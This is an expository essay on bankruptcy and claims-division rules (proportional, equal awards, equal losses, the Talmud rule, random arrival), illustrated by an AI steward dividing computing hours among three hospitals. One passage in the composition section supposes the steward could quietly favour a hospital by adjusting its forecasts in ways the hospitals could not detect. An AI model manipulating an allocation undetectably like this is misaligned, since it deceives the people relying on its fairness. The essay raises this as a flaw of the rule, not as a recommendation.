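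Bosmans and Lauwers point out that the same model describes taxation, with incomes before tax as the claims and the money left after tax as the endowment. The proportional rule is then a flat percentage. Equal awards taxes only the highest incomes, bringing them down to the same level. Equal losses is a poll tax, which charges everyone the same amount, or their whole income if that is less. Few people would defend a poll tax that left the poor with nothing. That objection is somewhat weaker for computing time, because a low income usually means hardship, but a hospital promised little computing time isn't necessarily poor, and Hospital A might be the richest of the three.

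Thomson also credits Maimonides with this rule, most likely because of his ruling on auctions of property belonging to the Temple in Jerusalem. Suppose three people bid 10, 20 and 24 coins, all withdraw together, and the property then sells for 3. The Temple is 21 coins short of the highest bid, and Maimonides makes each bidder pay 7. *Auctions with Endogenous Opting-Out Fees and Recursive Winning Procedures from the Talmud* (Schwarz 2016) classes this as equal awards and lists medieval commentators who would have divided the shortfall in three other ways.

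Thomson and Schwarz can both be right, because the same division can be described in two ways. The steward can be seen as splitting a bill of 21 coins equally, so that each bidder's part is 7. The three bidders can also be seen as keeping 3, 13 and 17 of the 54 coins they pledged in total, so that each loses 7.

Economists call this relation duality. Two rules S and S′ are dual if one divides the shortfall as the other divides the endowment. Writing C for the total of the claims,

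S(c, E) = c − S′(c, C − E).

The supplies of 400 and 200 hours illustrate this because they add up to 600, the total claimed. Dividing 400 hours by equal awards leaves the hospitals with losses of 0, 50 and 150, which are the awards they get when 200 hours are divided by equal losses. Dividing 400 hours by equal losses leaves each hospital 66⅔ short, which is what each gets when 200 hours are divided by equal awards. An argument for sharing hours equally can therefore be turned into an argument for sharing cuts equally, unless it gives a reason why gains matter more than losses or the other way round.

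The proportional rule is its own dual. With 400 hours to divide, it imposes losses of 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100, the same as its awards when there are 200. The Talmud rule and random arrival are also self-dual. At 300 hours the endowment equals the shortfall, so any self-dual rule must give each hospital half its claim, which is why three rows of the table agree there. Self-duality is useful to a steward because the result is the same whether the task is described as handing out hours or as making cuts. If the steward is told to "share equally", the result depends on that description.

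### The Talmud rule

The Talmud rule switches between equal awards and equal losses at the point where the endowment is half the total of the claims:

- if E is at most C/2, each claimant gets xᵢ = min(cᵢ/2, λ);
- if E is more than C/2, each claimant gets xᵢ = cᵢ − min(cᵢ/2, λ).

Below the switch, everyone gets the same amount, up to half their claim, and above it everyone loses the same amount, with the same limit. With 200 hours available, A gets 50, which is half of A's claim, and B and C get 75 each. With 400 hours, A loses 50 and B and C lose 75 each.

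Kaminski's vessels for this rule are shaped like hourglasses. Each has a lower bulb on the floor and an upper bulb hanging from the ceiling. Each bulb holds half the claim, and the neck between them holds a negligible amount. Aumann calculates the awards for these three claims at supplies from 0 to 600 hours, in steps of 50. All three claimants share equally until the supply reaches 150, when A has 50 and its lower bulb is full. B and C share the next 100 hours, which brings B to 100 and fills its lower bulb. C receives everything between 250 and 350. B and C then share until the supply reaches 450, when A starts receiving hours again.

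*Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud* supports the rule with a theorem about how it treats each pair of creditors. Aumann says he was looking for the method behind the Talmudic rulings, not the most logical method, so a steward shouldn't adopt the rule just because it is old.

The better argument for the Talmud rule is that it makes some sense to equalise gains below the halfway point and losses above it. Someone who recovers a small part of a debt will probably think about how much they got, and someone who recovers nearly all of it will think about how much is missing. The rule also never gives one hospital more than half its claim while another gets less than half. Equal awards does this at 200 hours, when A gets two thirds of its claim and C less than a quarter.

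A small claimant also gets unusual security. Hospital A receives 50 hours at any supply from 150 to 450, whereas its proportional award would vary between 25 and 75. But A gains nothing as supply rises within that range. If engineers restored 300 hours to a cluster that had fallen to 150, all 300 would go to B and C, and half of A's claim would still be unmet.

It is also hard to say why the switch should come at half of the claims. Thomson describes a family of rules that put it at any fraction θ, with equal awards when θ is 1 and equal losses when θ is 0. If θ were two thirds instead of a half, the hospitals would get 66⅔, 133⅓ and 200 of the 400 hours, which happens to be the proportional division. A half is the only value that makes the rule self-dual, so a steward that wants to treat gains and losses alike has a reason to choose it, though not a conclusive one, because the proportional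 rule also treats them alike and needs no switch.

### Random arrival

For n claimants, who can arrive in n! orders, O'Neill's rule has the formula

xᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ min(cᵢ, max(0, E − claims ahead of i)).

The rule averages each hospital's award over every possible order of arrival. With 200 hours to divide, B or C takes everything if it arrives first. If A arrives first, it takes 100 and the next hospital takes the other 100. The averages are 33⅓ for A and 83⅓ each for B and C. Thomson notes that some economists call this the "run-to-the-bank" rule.

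People already accept queues for many things, but they can object that a place in the queue may be a matter of luck. Averaging each hospital's share over every possible queue removes the luck and gives each hospital the hours it could expect if the steward drew the order by lot and served the hospitals in turn. With 400 hours, B would get its full 200 in three of the six orders, 100 in one and nothing in two, an average of 116⅔. If B's simulation needs all 200 hours to produce anything, B may prefer the draw to the average.

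Aumann mentions that two medieval commentators, Alfasi and Rashi, arrived at 33⅓, 83⅓ and 83⅓ for an estate of 200. The same numbers can be reached without a queue. All three claims cover the first 100 hours, so the hospitals split those three ways. Only B's and C's claims extend to the second 100, so they take 50 each. This reasoning treats the smaller claim as lying inside the larger ones, which seems natural for a pile of coins but rather artificial for promises of computing time, because any particular hour could go to any of the hospitals.

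The queue is artificial too. The hospitals' promises came on equal terms, and the steward has to decide on all of them at once. It isn't clear why A's award should depend on what it would have got by arriving first when no hospital did. The calculation also becomes harder to follow as claimants are added, since three hospitals can arrive in six orders and twenty can arrive in about 2.4 quintillion. A computer can estimate the average from a random sample of those orders, but a hospital could not check its award by hand.

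Another rule takes the average of all the permitted divisions. *Analysis of Conflicting Claims*, by Núñez Lugilde, Mirás Calvo and colleagues, documents software that computes this rule and ten others. Averaging the 15,251 ways of dividing 400 hours in whole numbers gives the hospitals about 56, 122 and 222 hours. The rule is self-dual, like random arrival, and with only two claimants both rules always agree with the Talmud rule. With three claimants the results can differ, so someone has to decide which set of possibilities should be averaged.

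### Which division is more equal

Equal awards divides the hours most equally, but the order of the other rules is less obvious. Economists compare them with a test they also use for incomes, named after Max Lorenz. They list each division's awards from smallest to largest and keep a running total. One division Lorenz dominates another if its running total is at least as high at every step and higher at one or more. This means that the claimant with the least gets at least as much, the two with the least together get at least as much, and so on.

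Only two totals matter for the three hospitals, since the third is always the whole endowment. In each pair below, the first number is the smallest award and the second is the sum of the two smallest.

| Rule | 400 hours | 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 100, 250 | 66⅔, 133⅓ |
| Proportional | 66⅔, 200 | 33⅓, 100 |
| Random arrival | 66⅔, 183⅓ | 33⅓, 116⅔ |
| Talmud | 50, 175 | 50, 125 |
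| Equal losses | 33⅓, 166⅔ | 0, 50 |

Bosmans and Lauwers ranked nine rules in this way and proved that equal awards dominates every rule that never gives a larger claimant less than a smaller one. In the 400-hour example, equal awards already gives A its whole claim, so the first total cannot rise above 100. To raise the second total above 250, the steward would have to give B more than 150, which would leave C with less than B despite C's larger claim. Equal losses ranks last among the rules that also never make a larger claimant lose less than a smaller one.

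Neither of the two rules in between always gives the more equal division. With 400 hours the proportional division is more equal than the Talmud division, and with 200 hours it is less equal. Bosmans and Lauwers show that this order always reverses when the endowment passes half the total claims. In their example, with claims of 500, 2,000 and 3,500, the Talmud rule gives the smallest claimant 250 whether there is 1,500 or 4,500 to divide. The proportional rule gives that claimant 125 in the first case and 375 in the second.

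Duality explains the reversal. The Talmud rule divides 200 hours fairly evenly. With 400 hours, each hospital loses the amount it would have received from 200, and subtracting fairly even losses from very uneven claims leaves uneven awards. The proportional rule takes 100 of the 200 lost hours from C, where the Talmud rule takes only 75, so the proportional awards are closer together.

Random arrival and the proportional rule can't be ranked even when the endowment is known to be below half the claims. Bosmans and Lauwers give two examples. With claims of 20 and 30 and an endowment of 10, random arrival gives 5 each and the proportional rule gives 4 and 6. But with claims of 10, 30 and 30 and an endowment of 30, the smallest claimant gets 3⅓ under random arrival and about 4.3 under the proportional rule.

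The Lorenz test measures how evenly the steward spreads the awards, so it favours small claims whether or not their holders are badly off. If it were applied to losses instead, the equal-losses rule would rank first. A steward that wants to keep the awards close together, but thinks equal awards goes too far, would need to know how bad the shortage will get before choosing between the proportional and Talmud rules. After the first breakdown, Hospital A would prefer the proportional rule, which gives it 66⅔ hours instead of 50. After the second, it would prefer the Talmud rule, which gives it 50 hours instead of 33⅓.

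## Consistency across groups of claimants

Suppose the steward divides the 400 hours among the three hospitals by the Talmud rule, and Hospital C uses its 225 hours and leaves. Hospitals A and B still hold promises of 100 and 200 hours, and 175 hours remain for them. If the steward applies the same rule to these two, it should presumably give them the 50 and 125 hours it announced at the start. Otherwise one of them would lose hours to the other just because C had collected first.

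A rule is consistent if this never happens. Whichever claimants leave with their awards, the rule gives each of the others the same award as before. Dietzenbacher, Tamura and Thomson (2023), in *Partial-implementation invariance and claims problems*, state this as an equation that must hold for every claimant i who stays. In slightly simplified notation, it is

Sᵢ(c, E) = Sᵢ(c′, E − the awards of those who left),

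where c′ lists the claims of those who stay. The two-person form, bilateral consistency, requires this only when all but two claimants leave. Converse consistency works in the other direction, from pairs to the whole group. If a proposed division gives every pair exactly what the rule would give those two from their joint hours, the rule must choose that division for everyone.

The proportional rule is consistent. It gives A and B 200 of the 400 hours between them, against claims of 300. After C leaves with the other 200, applying the rule again still gives A and B two thirds of their claims each. Equal awards, equal losses and the Talmud rule are also consistent, and the modern form of the Talmud rule comes from this property.

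### A puzzle in the Talmud

The hospitals' claims are the same size as three debts in the Talmud, the compendium of Jewish law whose oldest layer, the Mishna, dates from about 200 CE. A man promised his three wives 100, 200 and 300 dinars in their marriage contracts, and died leaving less than 600. The Mishna records these awards:

| Claim | Estate of 100 | Estate of 200 | Estate of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
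| 100 | 33⅓ | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 33⅓ | 75 | 100 |
| 300 | 33⅓ | 75 | 150 |

The awards from 100 are equal and the awards from 300 are proportional, but those from 200 are neither. According to *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*, the eleventh-century commentator Alfasi wrote that his predecessors had discussed the passage at length without making sense of it, and one modern scholar suspected copying errors. Hai Gaon, an earlier authority, thought that a ruling about a disputed garment might explain the numbers. He never said how, and according to *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, a textbook chapter, he eventually withdrew the suggestion.

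Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler turned the three cases into games in which claimants can form groups, and assumed that a group can secure whatever would remain after everyone outside it had been paid in full. With an estate of 200, the women with claims of 200 and 300 can together secure 100, and no other group short of all three can secure anything. A group's surplus is what it receives beyond what it can secure. The nucleolus, a standard solution for such games, makes the smallest surplus as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. If the first woman gets x, her surplus is x and the joint surplus of the other two is 100 − x. The smaller of these is largest when x is 50, and the other two then share the remaining 150 equally.

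The nucleolus matched all three rulings, but David Schmeidler invented it only in 1969, so the rabbis must have reasoned in some other way. The clue came from the game theorist A. I. Sobolev, who had shown that only the nucleolus satisfies a certain list of axioms. One of them was consistency, which suggested looking at how each pair of women divided their combined share.

### The contested garment

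Hai Gaon had in mind a ruling about two people holding one garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half, and the Mishna awards them three quarters and one quarter. The medieval commentator Rashi explained that the second person concedes half the garment, so the two dispute only the other half and split it equally.

For two claims c₁ and c₂ on an endowment E, each side concedes whatever exceeds its own claim. The first claimant therefore gets

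x₁ = max(E − c₂, 0) + ½ · [E − max(E − c₁, 0) − max(E − c₂, 0)].

The first term is what the second claimant concedes, and the bracket is what remains in dispute. If a garment is worth 100 and the claims are 50 and 80, the first claimant concedes 50 and the second concedes 20. They halve the remaining 30, so the first gets 35 and the second gets 65. The same reasoning appears in the Talmud for an inheritance in which one grandson claims half and two others together claim two thirds. They concede him a third, he concedes them half, and the two sides halve the remaining sixth, so he gets five twelfths.

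In *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud*, Aumann and Maschler proved that for any list of claims and any endowment, exactly one division agrees with the garment principle for every pair. That division is the one the Talmud rule gives. Here is the check for the hospitals' awards of 50, 125 and 225 hours:

| Pair | Joint hours | Conceded to each | In dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
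| A and B | 175 | 0, 75 | 100 | 50, 125 |
| A and C | 275 | 0, 175 | 100 | 50, 225 |
| B and C | 350 | 50, 150 | 150 | 125, 225 |

The hourglass vessels described earlier show that such a division always exists. For two claimants, the vessels divide the water as the garment principle requires. When the steward fills all the vessels together, the water reaches the same level in each, so connecting any two of them separately would move no water.

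Only one division of the 400 hours passes the test for every pair. If two different divisions both passed, some hospital would get more under the second than under the first, and another would get less. The garment principle rules this out, because neither hospital in a pair loses when their joint total rises and neither gains when it falls.

All this depends on accepting the garment principle for two claimants. The two people holding the garment cannot both be right about who owns it, whereas the hospitals' promises are all valid, and a hospital with a valid promise has less reason to settle for half of a dispute. Dietzenbacher and colleagues give an argument, adapted from Dagan, that does not need a dispute about ownership. It has three premises:

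- equal claims get equal awards;
- any part of a claim above the endowment makes no difference;
- the steward can first give each claimant whatever would remain after the other's full claim, then divide the rest, without changing the result.

Suppose A and B have 175 hours to share. By the third premise, the steward can first give B the 75 hours that A could never claim. That leaves 100 hours, with A still claiming 100 and B still claiming 125. By the second premise, B's claim counts as 100. The claims are now equal, so each hospital gets 50 of the remaining hours, which brings A's total to 50 and B's to 125.

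The second premise is the one open to question. A steward that counts C's promise in full, however few hours remain, will reject that premise and then have no reason to prefer the Talmud rule to proportional shares.

### Rules that fail

Random arrival agrees with the garment principle whenever there are only two claimants, but it is not consistent. It divides 400 hours into 66⅔ for hospital A, 116⅔ for B and 216⅔ for C. If C collects its hours and the steward recalculates with the remaining 183⅓, A concedes the 83⅓ above its claim, B concedes nothing, and they split the other 100 equally. A then gets 50 hours and B gets 133⅓, so A loses 16⅔ hours to B.

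If B collects first, A loses the same amount to C, but if A collects first, the shares of B and C don't change. A steward that recalculates after each withdrawal therefore brings back the race to collect first, which O'Neill's averaging was meant to replace. With other supplies, a claimant can gain by waiting. In an example from *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* with 250 to divide, the smallest creditor's award rises from 41⅔ to 50 once the middle creditor has left.

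The reason is that C takes 100, 200 or 300 hours, depending on the order of arrival, and 216⅔ is only the average. Fixing C's share at that average changes the average shares of the others. Random arrival also fails converse consistency. The division of 50, 125 and 225 is right for every pair by random arrival's own two-person standard, yet the rule gives a different division for the three hospitals together.

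To settle the argument between A and C, a steward might average their proposals of equal awards and equal losses. From 400 hours, this gives A 66⅔, B 141⅔ and C 191⅔. Once C leaves, A and B have 208⅓ hours, and averaging the two rules again gives them about 77 and 131, so this time A gains from C's departure. Thomson reports that no consistent rule for larger groups can agree with a weighted average of these two rules for pairs unless all the weight is on one of them. The Talmud rule avoids this problem because it switches between equal awards and equal losses instead of averaging them.

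### Young's theorem

In 1987 the game theorist Peyton Young identified all the rules that are continuous, treat equal claims equally, and are consistent. Continuity means that small changes in the claims or the endowment never cause a jump in the awards. *Asymmetric Parametric Division Rules* (Stovall, 2013) states the theorem so that it requires only the two-person form of consistency.

Young showed that these are exactly the parametric rules. A parametric rule works like a single dial that sets everyone's award. A function f(c, λ) gives the award for a claim of size c when the dial is at λ. As the steward turns the dial up, each award rises from zero to the full claim, sometimes pausing but never falling or jumping. The steward stops when the awards add up to the endowment:

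xᵢ = f(cᵢ, λ), with the same λ for everyone.

The earlier formulas for proportional shares and equal awards have this form, and equal losses and the Talmud rule can be written the same way. Stovall suggests thinking of λ as a measure of fairness, which f converts into an award for each claim.

Parametric rules are consistent. Under proportional shares, for example, a setting of two thirds gives each claimant two thirds of their claim and uses up the 400 hours. After C takes its 200, the same setting uses up exactly the 200 that remain, so the awards of A and B do not change.

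It is harder to show that every rule with the three properties has such a dial. Dietzenbacher and colleagues use a reference claimant in a version of the proof, and the idea is simplest for rules under which everyone with a claim gains whenever the supply rises. The reference claimant could be a small clinic that was promised one hour and shares hours with one other claimant. A schedule, f, records what the other claimant gets, for every size of claim, when the clinic gets a fraction λ of its hour. Under the proportional rule, for instance, a claimant with a claim of 100 hours gets 66⅔ hours when the clinic gets 40 minutes. The three properties ensure that the schedule depends on the size of a claim and not on who holds it.

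Take A's and B's awards from any division, and suppose A, B and the clinic share a supply of hours. As that supply grows from zero, A and B's combined award rises continuously from 0 to 300, so at some supply it equals their combined award in the original division. Consistency requires A and B to split that total as they did originally. If the clinic receives λ hours at that supply, consistency also requires A's and B's awards to match the schedule at λ. The same reasoning applies to A and C. Because A's award rises strictly with λ, only one value of λ fits it, so all three hospitals' awards match the schedule at that λ. Rules such as equal awards need a longer proof, because A's award stops rising once it reaches 100.

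Some rules that treat equals unequally are also consistent. One is a fixed queue of A, B, C. If A leaves with its 100 of the 400 hours, B and C still get 200 and 100. In a queue, each claimant has its own function of λ, which rises from zero to the full claim when that claimant's turn comes. Stovall shows that dropping equal treatment also allows stranger rules. In one example, the first of two claimants has priority when both claims are small or both are large, and the second has priority otherwise. Consistency cannot exclude this rule, because it restricts how a rule treats two claimants only when a third is involved.

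### Why a steward might want consistency

A's proposal and C's proposal are both parametric, so Young's theorem does not settle the hospitals' argument. The theorem narrows the choice only for a steward that has a reason to want consistency, and economists disagree about what that reason is. Some regard consistency as a principle of fairness and others as an operational convenience. In *On the Axiomatics of Resource Allocation*, Thomson (2012) disputes others' arguments for both views but defends a version of each.

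His case for fairness starts from solidarity among the people who remain when others leave. Suppose C leaves with its hours. Neither A nor B caused this, so it seems fair that they should both gain, both lose, or both stay where they were. But the steward must still divide the same total between them, so they cannot both gain or both lose, and solidarity requires that their awards stay the same. Random arrival violates solidarity because B gains hours that A loses. I find this argument more convincing than an appeal to tidiness, since A could raise it with the steward as a complaint.

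This is convenient when several AI agents each handle part of the population. Suppose one agent serves A and B, and another serves C. Under a parametric rule, a coordinator can send both agents the same λ, and each can work out its own awards without seeing the other's claims. If the coordinator instead sends each agent a total to divide, a consistent rule still gives the right awards. With random arrival, the first agent would receive 183⅓ hours and, applying the rule correctly, would give A 50 hours instead of 66⅔, so A's award would depend on how the operator had organised the agents.

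The totals still have to come from a calculation that covers everyone. If the coordinator gave each agent 200 hours, the Talmud rule would produce awards of 50, 150 and 200, and C would get 25 hours less than under the joint division. Record-keeping can also affect awards. Dietzenbacher and colleagues describe a rule that is proportional for up to three claimants and uses equal awards for four or more. It never changes the remaining awards if claimants who have received their awards stay on the list with claims of zero, but it can change them if someone deletes those claimants.

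Converse consistency lets people check a division pair by pair. If all 190 pairs among twenty claimants have the right split under the Talmud rule, the whole division is right. Two claimants can check their own split without knowing anyone else's claim. The two-person case may also be the best place to start a negotiation. *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* recommends asking people how they would solve a simple case, perhaps with two claimants, and generalising from their answer.

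A hospital could object that its share should depend on the whole group, including C after C has collected its hours. Suppose the hospitals agree that nobody should get less than a third of the largest award. A steward using the Talmud rule would then have to raise A's award above 50, because C gets far more than 150. After C leaves, A and B have between 175 and 200 hours to divide, and the Talmud rule gives A 50 again. That is at least a third of B's award, so A loses the increase, even though C still has its hours and A can still compare its award with C's.

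Under consistency, C's claim can affect how many hours A and B have between them, but not how they split those hours. The objection therefore holds only if there is a reason why C's presence should favour A over B. A floor tied to the largest award is one such reason, and a guarantee that depends on the number of claimants is another. Thomson discusses a minimum award of one nth of the claim, or of the endowment if that is smaller, where n is the number of claimants. With 400 hours, A's minimum is 33⅓ when three hospitals share and would be 50 if only two did. A rule that awards these minimums, recalculates them and repeats until nothing remains is not consistent.

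If the claimants have agreed on a standard of this kind, the steward can still follow it by calculating the awards once for the whole group and honouring them in whatever order people collect. The steward then needs the full list of claims in one place, and it must not let another agent recalculate any part of the division.

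## How awards should respond when supply or claims change

Consistency applies when some claimants take their hours and leave. A steward will also have to revise awards when repairs restore part of the supply, a promise grows, or another hospital makes a valid claim. People may already have planned around the earlier awards. The weakest axioms for these revisions restrict only whether an award can rise or fall.

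### More hours, larger claims and new claimants

Endowment monotonicity requires that nobody gets less when there is more to divide. A steward can violate this even if each of its decisions is sensible on its own. Suppose it has promised Hospitals A, B and C 100, 200 and 300 hours. It uses equal losses for mild shortages, where an equal sacrifice seems natural, and proportional shares once the supply falls to half of what it promised. With 300 hours, the hospitals get 50, 100 and 150. If engineers then restore a single hour, the steward switches to equal losses and A's award falls from 50 hours to 20 minutes, which gives A a reason to hope that repairs fail.

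The proportional, equal-awards, equal-losses, Talmud and random arrival rules all satisfy the axiom. The Talmud rule does so even though A's award stays the same over a wide range of supply, because the axiom only requires that no award fall as supply grows.

Claims monotonicity requires that a claimant's award not fall when its claim grows and nothing else changes. If A had been promised 200 hours instead of 100, its award from 400 hours would have risen from 66⅔ to about 114 under the proportional rule and from 100 to 133⅓ under equal awards. It would have risen to 100 under both equal losses and the Talmud rule, from 33⅓ and 50 respectively. Thomson lists some natural additions: no other claimant's award should rise, A's award should not rise by more than its claim did, and no other award should fall by more than that amount.

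Under population monotonicity, no existing claimant should gain when a new one arrives and the endowment stays the same. For example, if Hospital D joins with a valid promise of 200 hours and the supply is still 400 hours, no other hospital should receive more hours than before.

| Rule | A, B, C before | A, B, C, D after |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 66⅔, 133⅓, 200 | 50, 100, 150, 100 |
| Equal awards | 100, 150, 150 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
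| Equal losses | 33⅓, 133⅓, 233⅓ | 0, 100, 200, 100 |
| Talmud | 50, 125, 225 | 50, 100, 150, 100 |

D gets 100 hours under all four rules, but which hospitals give up those hours depends on the rule. Under equal awards, B and C give up 50 each. Under equal losses, A, B and C each give up 33⅓, which leaves A with nothing. The axiom requires only that no existing hospital gain when D arrives, so it does not determine which of them should give up hours.

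All four rules satisfy this axiom because they are parametric. The dial setting that used up 400 hours among three hospitals would use more than 400 once D joins, so the steward has to turn the dial down, which raises no award. Random arrival also satisfies it, since an extra hospital in the queue can only delay the others. The axiom excludes the earlier rule that divides hours proportionally among up to three claimants and equally among four or more, because D's arrival would raise A's award from 66⅔ hours to 100.

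*Historical claims problems* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) treats these three axioms, along with consistency, as forms of solidarity. The axioms are worth having, but they can't settle the disagreement between A and C, because both proposals satisfy them. Thomson observes that monotonicity is much easier to achieve in this model than in many other allocation problems.

### When the forecast is wrong

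Suppose the steward announced its division of the 400 hours, the hospitals drew up their schedules, and then the second failure left only 200. The steward could go back to the original promises and divide 200 hours among claims of 100, 200 and 300. Or it could treat the announced awards as the claims and divide 200 hours among those. Composition down requires both methods to give the same result. For any endowment E and smaller endowment E′,

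S(c, E′) = S(S(c, E), E′).

| Rule | Announced from 400 | 200 divided using the announcement | 200 divided using the promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 66⅔, 133⅓, 200 | 33⅓, 66⅔, 100 | 33⅓, 66⅔, 100 |
| Equal awards | 100, 150, 150 | 66⅔, 66⅔, 66⅔ | 66⅔, 66⅔, 66⅔ |
| Equal losses | 33⅓, 133⅓, 233⅓ | 0, 50, 150 | 0, 50, 150 |
| Talmud | 50, 125, 225 | 25, 62½, 112½ | 50, 75, 75 |
| Random arrival | 66⅔, 116⅔, 216⅔ | 33⅓, 58⅓, 108⅓ | 33⅓, 83⅓, 83⅓ |

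The announced awards exceed the new supply by 200 hours. In the equal-losses row, an equal cut would take 66⅔ hours from each hospital, but A has only 33⅓, so it drops to zero and B and C lose 83⅓ each.

Under the Talmud rule, the 200 hours are exactly half of the 400 announced, so each hospital gets half its announced award. A gets 25 hours instead of 50, and C gains 37½. The rule fails because its switch depends on half of each claim, and those halves shrink when awards replace the promises. The result therefore depends on the forecast. If the steward had announced 500 hours, A would have ended with 33⅓.

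Composition up covers forecasts that turn out too low. The steward divides the smaller endowment E, subtracts those awards from the claims, and divides the extra hours among what is still unpaid. The total should match a direct division of the larger endowment E′:

S(c, E′) = S(c, E) + S(c − S(c, E), E′ − E).

Suppose the steward expected 200 hours but 400 arrive. Under equal awards, each hospital first gets 66⅔ hours, leaving unmet claims of 33⅓, 133⅓ and 233⅓. Dividing the extra 200 hours among those claims brings the totals to 100, 150 and 150, the same as dividing all 400 at once. The proportional and equal-losses rules also give the same totals either way, but the Talmud rule does not. It first gives 50, 75 and 75, then adds 25, 62½ and 112½, for totals of 75, 137½ and 187½. Dividing all 400 hours at once would have given 50, 125 and 225.

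In these examples, a forecast that is too high favours C and one that is too low favours A. A steward using the Talmud rule this way could help either hospital by being more or less cautious in its forecasts, and every calculation would still be correct. The hospitals would have trouble telling whether it had done so.

Each composition axiom guarantees endowment monotonicity, meaning that nobody's award falls when supply grows. Under composition down, a rule divides a smaller supply by treating the earlier awards as claims. Since no rule gives anyone more than their claim, nobody gets more from the smaller supply than from the larger one. Under composition up, a rule divides any extra hours separately and adds the results to the earlier awards. Since no award is negative, nobody ends up with less.

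### Whether the original promises still count

A defender of the Talmud rule can reasonably reply that the steward could keep the original promises and recalculate from them whenever the supply changes. It would then give the hospitals 50, 75 and 75 of the 200 hours, regardless of its earlier forecast. If the supply later rose to 400, it could raise these awards to 50, 125 and 225 without taking hours back from anyone, because the rule satisfies endowment monotonicity. Composition seems to solve a problem that arises only if the steward discards the original promises.

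Sometimes, though, the announcement changes what people are owed. The hospitals might have signed new contracts for the announced amounts, or relied on those amounts and turned down computing time elsewhere. A second AI agent might take over with only the current awards in its files. The hospitals might also disagree about which document governs. Under the Talmud rule, when the supply falls to 200, A will appeal to the original promises and C to the announcement, and the choice will change each one's award by at least 25 hours. Under a rule that satisfies composition, both documents lead to the same awards.

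That protection holds only if every hospital's claim comes from the same document. Suppose C alone signs a new contract for its proportional award of 200 hours, while A and B still hold their original promises of 100 and 200. If the steward then has to divide 200 hours, the proportional rule gives the hospitals 40, 80 and 80. C would have received 100 if it had refused to sign, or if everyone had signed. Thomson describes a stronger version of composition down that prevents this by requiring the same division for any mixture of old claims and announced awards. He calls it a very strong requirement, but the equal awards rule meets it. If C alone had signed for its equal award of 150 hours, all three would still get 66⅔. A steward using another rule should update all the claims together or leave them all unchanged.

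### The theorem that leaves three rules

Moulin (2000), in *Priority Rules and Other Asymmetric Rationing Methods*, proved that the proportional, equal-awards and equal-losses rules are the only ones that satisfy all of the following:

- equal treatment of equals;
- scale invariance, so that multiplying every claim and the endowment by the same number multiplies every award by that number;
- composition down;
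- composition up;
- consistency.

Herrero (2000) also characterises the three rules jointly in *The Three Musketeers. Old Solutions to Bankruptcy Problems*, and casts the Talmud rule as D'Artagnan, the fourth musketeer. The published version is Herrero and Villar (2001), *The three musketeers*.

With only A and B as claimants, plotting A's award against B's as the supply grows from 0 to 300 hours gives an idea of why so few rules survive. The proportional rule traces a straight line. Equal awards has one bend, where A has its full 100 hours and B takes the rest. Equal losses also has one bend, where A starts to receive something, and the Talmud rule has two. Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, describes a short proof by Thomson that uses these paths. Scale invariance forces the paths to consist of straight pieces, and counting the bends shows which paths can extend consistently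 to larger groups.

The theorem applies only when there are at least three potential claimants and the steward can divide the resource as finely as it likes. If A and B were the only hospitals that could ever hold promises, consistency would not restrict the choice of rule, and more rules would satisfy the axioms. For goods in whole units, Moulin found that only priority rules satisfy consistency and the two composition axioms, so treating equal claims equally requires a lottery or some other device outside the model.

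Equal treatment of equals is reasonable for the three hospitals because their promises came on the same terms. Without this requirement, Moulin's other axioms allow the steward to sort claimants into ranked classes and meet every claim in one class before moving to the next. Within a class of three or more, the steward must still use the proportional rule, or a version of equal awards or equal losses that may give some claimants more weight. A contract that puts one hospital first is therefore consistent with the theorem, and the steward faces the same choice again among the hospitals that share the next rank.

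### Choosing among the three

One more axiom is enough to select each rule. Self-duality, which requires the steward to divide hours and cuts in the same way, selects the proportional rule, because equal awards and equal losses are duals of each other and so neither is self-dual.

The axiom that selects equal awards requires the rule to pay small claims in full. A claim is small enough if the endowment would cover everybody after every larger claim was cut down to its size. With 400 hours, cutting B's and C's claims to 100 brings the total to 300, so A must get its full 100. B does not qualify, because the total is still 500 after C's claim is cut to 200. With only 200 hours, even A's claim is too large. *Sustainability in bankruptcy problems* (2002) calls qualifying claims "sustainable" and shows that equal awards is the only rule that pays them in full and also satisfies composition down.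 Those two axioms are therefore enough to arrive at equal awards, without consistency or scale invariance.

Equal losses comes from the dual axiom, which replaces the endowment with the shortfall and gives the small claim nothing. When the supply drops to 200 hours, the shortfall is 400 hours, more than the 300 the three claims would total after the same trimming, so A must get nothing. Villar and Herrero (1998) call this principle preeminence and present it as the opposite of sustainability in how it treats people whose claims are much smaller than everyone else's.

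Settling small claims completely has some practical appeal because it leaves fewer people with anything to dispute. American bankruptcy law lets a reorganisation plan put small unsecured claims in a separate class for administrative convenience. In the hospitals' case, though, moving from proportional shares to equal awards with 400 hours available takes 50 hours from C and gives 33⅓ to A and 16⅔ to B.

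Preeminence can be defended, though it sounds harsh. When A gets none of the 200 hours, it loses 100, while B and C lose 150 each, so A still bears the smallest loss. This argument is persuasive if A can do its work elsewhere and the hospitals suffer roughly in proportion to the hours they lose. It is much less persuasive if A is left unable to do anything.

### Why size can matter

Of the theorem's premises, scale invariance is the hardest to accept in general. Thomson calls it an error to read the premise as "independence of the measurement unit", as the abstract of Moulin's paper does. That reading makes rejecting scale invariance seem as silly as letting the awards depend on whether the steward counts hours or minutes. Writing 400 hours as 24,000 minutes leaves the problem unchanged, but dividing 40 hours among claims of 10, 20 and 30 is a different problem, and scale invariance requires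 the steward to divide the 40 hours in the same proportions as the 400. Schlegel adds that a rule with a fixed quantity built into it can handle a change of units, because the quantity is converted too, so a guarantee of 50 hours becomes a guarantee of 3,000 minutes.

Suppose three people claim 30, 60 and 90 litres of water a day, 120 litres are available, and each person needs 3 litres a day to survive. Proportional shares are 20, 40 and 60 litres, so everyone lives. If the claims fall to 3, 6 and 9 litres and the supply to 12, but each person still needs 3, proportional shares are 2, 4 and 6. The first person dies while the third gets twice what he needs to survive. Equal awards would give them 3, 4½ and 4½ litres, and everyone would live. A steward could reasonably use proportional shares for the large supply and equal awards for the small one, but this would violate scale invariance.

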